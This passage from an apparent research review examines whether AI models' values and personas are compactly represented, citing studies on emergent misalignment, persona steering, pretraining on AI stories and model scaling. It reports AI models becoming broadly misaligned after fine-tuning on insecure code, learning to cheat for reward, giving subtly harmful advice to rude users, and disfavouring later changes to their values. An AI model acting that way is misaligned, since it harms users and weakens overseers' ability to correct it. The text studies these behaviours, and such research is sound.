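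*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives stronger evidence for a local effect. It uses the model's representations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question is to the centre of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A single setting for the speaker's character would not by itself produce this pattern. Asking a model to play an evil character gave a different relationship between distance and harm.

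The same paper reports that no general misalignment direction transfers between different misaligned models. Nadaf found the opposite in three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction (similarity 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes). All three started from the same assistant and learned from similar kinds of advice, so they may have had an unusual amount in common.

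*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports a role for personas by manipulating them more directly. The researchers trained a model on some behaviour, such as cheating to earn a reward, under a prompt that assigned it a persona such as "Competitor". They had first taught some copies of the model to write ordinary web text the same way under that prompt as under the default one, which brought the persona closer to the default. In these copies, behaviours learned under the persona prompt spread much more widely. For cheating under the Competitor prompt, a score for how far the behaviour stayed confined to its training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. The first step used unrelated text with no bad behaviour, so the content of that text is unlikely to explain the wider spread.

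Broad change may also have a simpler cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehaving in one topic only, and has a lower loss. This would explain why training reaches the general solution easily. It is also compatible with the inference account, since pretraining on correlated traits could make that solution easy to reach.

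*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* tests the idea of shared traits more broadly by measuring, in three models, how bringing out one tendency affects others. The pattern of side effects depended on which of four methods the researchers used to bring out a tendency. If a single variable linked two tendencies, we would expect any method that changed one to change the other. The paper therefore treats the result as a challenge to a strong form of the persona selection model.

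### Damage to the ability to tell personas apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning both selects a worse persona and damages the model's ability to represent different people. They asked four models to answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models answered each question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

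After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme answers. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with a rise to 48% after training on secure code. The models also became less consistent when the same character answered the same question again. Their consistency score fell by 75% on average, compared with 60% after training on secure code, so most of this loss did not depend on harmful content. Their general knowledge was largely unaffected.

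The researchers then examined the activations of one model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 characters. They estimated the number of dimensions along which the characters differed using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Ten components with equal variance give a ratio of 10, and the ratio approaches 1 as a single component dominates. Making every character more malicious by the same amount would not change the ratio, because the differences between characters would stay the same. At the last layer, training on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5%, 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra reduction was only half a percentage point.

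This shows that selecting a worse persona is not all that happens, at least near the model's output. Another result supports this. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when playing toxic characters, but most of the models trained on insecure code rated both highly when not playing anyone. However, the researchers trained only one copy of Qwen3-235B on each dataset, and collapse alone does not explain why the classroom framing prevented misalignment in GPT-4o. Persona selection and collapse could easily occur together.

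If collapse from harmful fine-tuning makes characters less distinct, a misaligned model's representation of character may seem more compact than it was after pretraining. Measurements made before fine-tuning, like Nadaf's, avoid this problem.

### Traits absorbed from stories

In the fine-tuning examples so far, the Assistant itself behaved badly. *Story Imprinting* used stories about people instead. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and begins to give subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. After this training, the Assistant gave such advice in 16% of conversations with rude users, compared with 0.9% after training on stories without the harmful advice. It never did so with polite users.

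A preference can transfer to the Assistant even when no character states it. In another set of stories, advisers gave good help with spreadsheets, but the narrator described body language that suggested either pleasure or reluctance. The researchers then had the Assistant choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about advisers who enjoyed spreadsheets, and 16% after stories about advisers who disliked them. It chose a logic puzzle over comforting books or films 61% and 32% of the time, respectively, although neither activity had appeared in the stories. Apparently, the model inferred more about the characters than they said, and this influenced the Assistant's choices.

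The researchers also gave different kinds of character arbitrary habits. Helpful characters talked about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers swapped the habits in half of the runs. After training, the Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. A prompt that made the Assistant dismissive reversed the preference.

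For this to happen, the model must represent helpfulness similarly for human characters and the Assistant. This supports the idea of a shared character variable, but one that plays a different role than in emergent misalignment. The model seems to use helpfulness to determine which habits apply, and the habits don't seem to change how helpful the Assistant is.

The similarity extends beyond broad values such as honesty and kindness. When the researchers made two groups of characters identical except for the university on their mugs or sweatshirts, the Assistant adopted the habits of characters at elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of the other characters 21.7% of the time. The training set consisted entirely of artificial stories. When the researchers diluted the stories with text resembling pretraining data, a base model adopted the habits much less.

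### Changing the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether descriptions of AI in pretraining text affect how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text was artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

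They then asked each base model to act as an AI assistant and choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Many of the artificial documents described situations similar to those in the test, so the researchers also used a separate set of questions with no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
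|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Changing the text clearly changed the behaviour. The benefit of the positive documents extended to new situations, but the harm from the negative ones did not. If a shared variable were responsible, both effects should spread somewhat, but the negative documents had so little effect even on matching questions that a small spread would be hard to detect. The new situations also involved much the same risks, such as deception and seeking power, so the experiment shows that the model learned what AI systems tend to do when the stakes are high, but not that a general trait such as honesty changed.

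The effect of the positive documents survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained on the negative documents also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They trained only one copy of each model, and a choice between two written options is a simple test of behaviour.

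Better pretraining did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. On the inference account, a model that starts out expecting the Assistant to be good should need more evidence to change its estimate, but this protection would be small. If we treat the drop from 45% to 9% as a change in the probability of a bad persona, it lowers the odds by a factor of about 8. A single insecure answer in the earlier example raises them by a factor of 12, which is enough to outweigh the drop.

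None of these experiments changes how strongly writers' traits correlate across topics, which is the proposed reason a model learns a shared variable. Nadaf suggests weakening that correlation in the pretraining text to prevent emergent misalignment. Doing so would also test the explanation, much as Joshi and colleagues did with artificial agents. If a model pretrained on the altered text still formed the same shared subspace, the correlation could not be the cause.

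## Whether value dispositions stay compact as models grow

Developers train larger models on much the same kind of text as smaller ones. If value dispositions are compact because human traits are correlated, a larger model should learn those correlations too. It should also learn differences between people that a small model misses, so the number of dimensions needed to describe its value dispositions may grow even if this explanation is right.

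### What a better predictor should learn

How strongly traits go together depends on the text, not the model's size. A factor, such as warmth, is a direction along which many traits vary together. A small model has little capacity, and weak factors barely affect its loss, so it should learn mainly the strongest ones. A larger model should estimate the strongest factors more accurately and also learn some of the weaker ones.

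Suppose the people in a collection of text differ along 58 independent factors with a total variance of 100. One factor has a variance of 40, another has 20, eight have 2 each, and the remaining 48 have 0.5 each. Suppose also that a model represents only the part of each factor's variance that exceeds a cut-off, so it omits any factor whose variance is below the cut-off. Information theory gives this rule for compressing normally distributed quantities with the least squared error. A better model has a lower cut-off.

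| | Cut-off | Factors represented | Dimensions needed for 90% of the variance | Share held by the top two | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1.7 |
| Medium model | 1 | 10 | 4 | 88% | 2.3 |
| Large model | 0.1 | 58 | 35 | 63% | 4.4 |
| The text itself | 0 | 58 | 38 | 60% | 4.9 |

The number of dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variance rises from 4 to 35 between the medium and large models. But the top two factors still explain most of the variance, and the participation ratio, which Costa and Vicente used to compare fine-tuned models, only about doubles. Whether character stayed compact therefore depends on the measure used.

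Traits might instead be compact in small models only because those models lack room for more. In that case, the share held by the top two factors should keep falling as models grow, towards the 3% they would hold if all 58 factors were equal. If correlations in the text are the cause, the share should level off, at 60% in this example. Distinguishing the two explanations would require models of at least three sizes. The small transformers that used about 10 dimensions despite having room for 242 are some evidence against the first explanation, but they were trained on artificial data.

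The weaker factors could matter a great deal in practice. A small model might represent cruelty and coldness with one variable because cold characters are often cruel. A larger model might learn to separate them from enough examples of characters who are cold but decent, such as a brusque surgeon. A probe for the old shared variable would then wrongly flag those characters as cruel and miss cruel characters who are charming.

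### Why compactness might weaken

A larger model can recognise more individual authors, so it needs general traits less when reading their work. It still needs those traits for unfamiliar authors, and it may need them for the first few sentences by a famous writer, until it recognises who is writing.

Larger models may also learn how people's values depend on the situation. An accountant might be honest with clients and evasive with a spouse. A model that represents this needs separate numbers for honesty at work and honesty at home, or a general number plus a correction for each setting. Lampinen and colleagues found that the opposite-day prompt also reversed a direction separating ethical from unethical answers. In their longer conversations, reversals were strongest in the largest Gemma model, as we would expect if larger models adapt a trait more closely to its context. However, the model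 may only have been tracking the current speaker.

Text by and about AI systems could change the correlations themselves. Marks and colleagues suggest that descriptions of earlier chatbots are gradually building up a concept of an AI assistant that later models can draw on. Suppose that a fraction p of writers are AI systems, and that these differ from people by an average of d₁ on one trait and d₂ on another. Mixing the two groups adds this much to the covariance of the traits:

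p(1 − p) · d₁ · d₂

If 30% of writers are AI systems that are one standard deviation above people in both politeness and carefulness, the formula gives 0.21. Politeness and careful work then have a correlation of 0.17 in the combined text, even if they are unrelated within each group. AI text could therefore make traits more compact, but the new factor would mainly separate AI systems from people. AI text could also weaken links that hold among people. A chatbot may politely invent a citation with no wish to mislead, so the more such text a model is trained on, the less a fake citation indicates about a writer's character.

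Longer post-training might add tendencies that belong to no persona, which would be consistent with the shoggoth and router views. The main concern is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go this way without seeing any human games. Those networks pursue a goal without having learned any personas, so a language model could in principle learn to do the same if reinforcement learning continued long enough.

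Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training will give models more opportunity to learn such tendencies. They think models are most likely to learn them from tasks no human character would perform, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. But they did not notice personas becoming a worse guide to how AI assistants behave during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They find it plausible that the persona selection model will remain as useful as it has been, or that it will become much less useful.

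Even if this happened, the variables learned in pretraining could stay as compact as before, but they would explain less of what the model does. A developer might find that the probe for malice still works on fiction while the assistant does harm for a reason the probe wasn't built to detect.

### Why it might last

Reusing an existing variable should usually take less training than building a new one. Marks and colleagues note that nearly all post-training examples are dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have given the desired reply. A model that can already portray such a person only has to learn to do so more reliably. They compare this reuse to evolution turning the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

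Some measurements fit this argument. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions for different moral concerns, such as fairness, form during pretraining, and that post-training changes some of them instead of building new ones. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracts eight persona vectors from each of several models, including three trained to reason at length before answering. The vectors' effective rank, which measures how many independent directions they amount to, ranged from 1.85 to 3.74 out of a possible 8. Reasoning training evidently did not spread these traits over eight separate directions. However, the vectors come from prompted personas, so they can't show whether the training added something that no persona prompt brings out.

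The correlations in human writing should also persist. New AI text may dilute the archive of novels, letters and forum posts, but it doesn't change their contents, and a model trained on them still has to predict what new characters will say and do. Only a change in the mix of text, such as filtering out fiction, would greatly reduce the training pressure to learn how traits go together in stories.

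### Measurements at more than one size

Few studies vary model size. Geng and colleagues measured their 385 trait directions in a single 7-billion-parameter model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and left other sizes to future work. Nadaf's shared subspace comes from a 14-billion-parameter model. The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that a large commercial model can still have usable directions, but they don't show how many directions it takes to represent the model's character.

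In *The Assistant Axis*, the number of dimensions needed for roles rises with model size, from 4 in Gemma (27 billion parameters) to 8 in Qwen (32 billion) and 19 in Llama (70 billion). This matches the invented example, but the models come from different families, so differences in training text or post-training could equally explain the rise.

The same study also compared how the roles were arranged along each component for every pair of models. On the leading component, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three pairs. On the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. On the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs. A strong factor in the text should make models agree on the leading component, while weaker factors should vary more from model to model. But developers had trained all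 three models to be assistants, and the leading component runs from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones, so post-training may account for some of the agreement.

Zeng and colleagues found large differences between model families when they compared Qwen3-8B with gpt-oss-20b. Of 19 general traits, Qwen3-8B showed 3 strongly without steering, and steering brought out the other 16. gpt-oss-20b showed 7 by default, steering brought out another 7, 4 resisted, and the method failed altogether for evil. The researchers suggest that post-training had disposed gpt-oss-20b more firmly toward some traits and against others. Comparing these two models to study the effect of size would therefore also pick up differences in how the two companies train their models.

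Reblitz-Richardson (2026) varies size within one model family in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, comparing OLMo-2 base models with 1.5 and 7.3 billion parameters. For each of six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and sanctity, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish sentences involving that concern from matched neutral ones. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. By the formula used earlier for correlated behaviours, a single shared direction would account for about 38% of the total, compared with 17% if the six were unrelated.

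The six directions were arranged similarly in both models, which suggests that the shared part persists through a nearly fivefold increase in size. They also spanned five dimensions in both, but this is uninformative because six directions can span at most five once we subtract their average. The probes also detect what a sentence is about. A sentence about cruelty to animals involves care whether its writer is appalled or amused, so these directions need not represent anyone's values.

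Other work supports the idea that larger models learn the main structure more exactly, though for emotions rather than values. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that mature small models from five architectures arrange 21 emotions in much the same way. Across twelve models, the arrangement was clearer in larger models, but the layer where it was clearest depended on the model family.

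Results from two larger models seem to contradict the prediction that weaker factors emerge with size. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes personas to models with 72 and 90 billion parameters, first by age and gender only, then also by education, decision style and background. The personas' activations moved closer together with the extra detail, when they should have spread out. But the plots show only the first three principal components, so finer distinctions along other directions would not appear. Longer descriptions written to one template may also produce similar activations because they share more words.

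A direct test would extract hundreds of trait directions from each model in one family of base models trained on the same text, ranging from perhaps 1 to 70 billion parameters. The number of traits has to be much larger than the expected number of dimensions, or it will limit the count, as it did with the six moral concerns. The test would also have to use the same passages at every size, because a larger model writes richer characters, and its own text would contain more differences to measure.

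### Emergent misalignment in larger models

In the largest study comparing models of different sizes, harmful training in one topic spread more to other topics in larger models. It should spread less if growing models replaced general dispositions with separate ones for each topic. In this study, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, once on insecure code and once on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral openings, such as one about how the speaker would react to a betrayal, and another model scored each completion's alignment from 0 to 10.

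The gap between the secure and insecure versions grew with model size (correlation 0.67). It averaged 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, and was close to zero for the smallest. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant gap in both training runs. When bad medical advice replaced the code, all 12 models tested became misaligned to some degree, and the correlation with size was 0.90. There is therefore no general size below which the effect disappears.

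These models come from four families and differ in more than size. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is as large as the post-trained version, but its average gap was only 1.82 points. Larger models may also have had more time to overgeneralise. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code skill after 8 of its 40 training steps, before any misalignment appeared, while Llama-3.1-70B had learned 87% after 28 steps. Since every model trained for one pass through the examples, a model that learned faster would spend more of that pass training on a skill it had already learned.

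Few studies compare models of different sizes within one family, and their results conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment with bad medical advice in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for Qwen3-8B. They also cite an analysis of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, although that trend could be due to chance.

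On balance, the evidence suggests that dispositions do not break up by topic as models grow, and that bad behaviour in one topic remains linked to bad behaviour in others, at least up to several hundred billion parameters. The evidence shows less about how models store this link, because the imagined model with 1,000 separate characters also became broadly misaligned, even though it had no variable for malice.

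### Coherent choices and compact storage

Preferences also seem to become more consistent with size. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a score to each outcome. In their model, the score for outcome x varies randomly around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

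P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices between each pair of three outcomes.

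Choices can be coherent without compact values. If someone ranked the 500 outcomes at random and always chose the higher-ranked one, the choices would contain no cycles, but nothing shorter than the full list would describe them. A model's choices could also depend only on kindness and honesty and still be inconsistent, if the wording of a question changed how much weight each received.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's score from a model's activations, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. A single direction in a large model's activations therefore seems to summarise how much the model favours an outcome. This direction could reflect a general disposition or the sum of hundreds of separate considerations. Changing one consideration and checking whether the others change too would help to distinguish these possibilities.

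The models' scores also became more alike as the models improved. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining text is the cause. If so, the convergence would be consistent with models estimating the same structure more accurately as they improve. But developers also post-train their assistants in similar ways, and the study has no comparison that separates the two possible causes.

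Larger models are not more consistent at everything. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

They define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes are entirely random. They measured it by asking each question at least 30 times. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, larger models' mistakes were about as random as smaller models' or more so, though this trend was noisy.

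Hägele and colleagues found that mistakes became more random the longer a model reasoned. This need not conflict with the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked for a one-letter choice between two outcomes, which gives a model little time to reason. The main measure Hägele and colleagues used also requires a right answer, so it mostly measures ability. However, they also gave models open-ended safety questions, and in one example Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

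Even that doesn't rule out a compact disposition, because a single variable can produce varied behaviour. The dishonest writer in the earlier example told the truth 30% of the time. A change in the variable itself during a task would be a better sign of instability. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that larger models stay closer to an assigned persona over long dialogues, but that even the largest drift from it, especially when the dialogue has a practical goal. This suggests that characters become more stable as models grow, but not completely stable.

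### Compact, good and capable

A variable that runs from kind to cruel is just as compact in a cruel model as in a kind one. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences that few people would endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. More capable models were less favourable to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but also less favourable to having their values changed later.

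Agreement with people improves slowly as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a power law with an exponent of 0.10 to models' answers to moral dilemmas. At that rate, a tenfold increase in size changes the measure of agreement by a factor of 1.26. The larger models' results also varied less, but models can agree closely with one another and still share the same faults.

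The explanation also doesn't imply that a more capable model will have better values. To predict text well, a model needs an accurate picture of both cruel and kind people. Geng and colleagues found competence and warmth on separate components, so a model can represent both a brilliant villain and a brilliant doctor. A larger model would probably portray either one better, and developers have to choose between them in post-training.

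Capability and a desirable trait can still rise together for other reasons. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared the scores of 63 base models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and TruthfulQA. In the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, truthfulness scores fell as reasoning scores rose (correlation −0.989). In larger models from several other families, the two rose together. The relationship changed at sizes ranging from 120 million to 7 billion parameters, and families trained on carefully selected text showed no decline at any size tested.

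The fall in small models may have little to do with dishonesty, because a model can lose points on TruthfulQA just by learning more of what people wrongly believe. The differences between families suggest that the training recipe matters as well as size, and that a developer can't rely on size alone to make a model more truthful.
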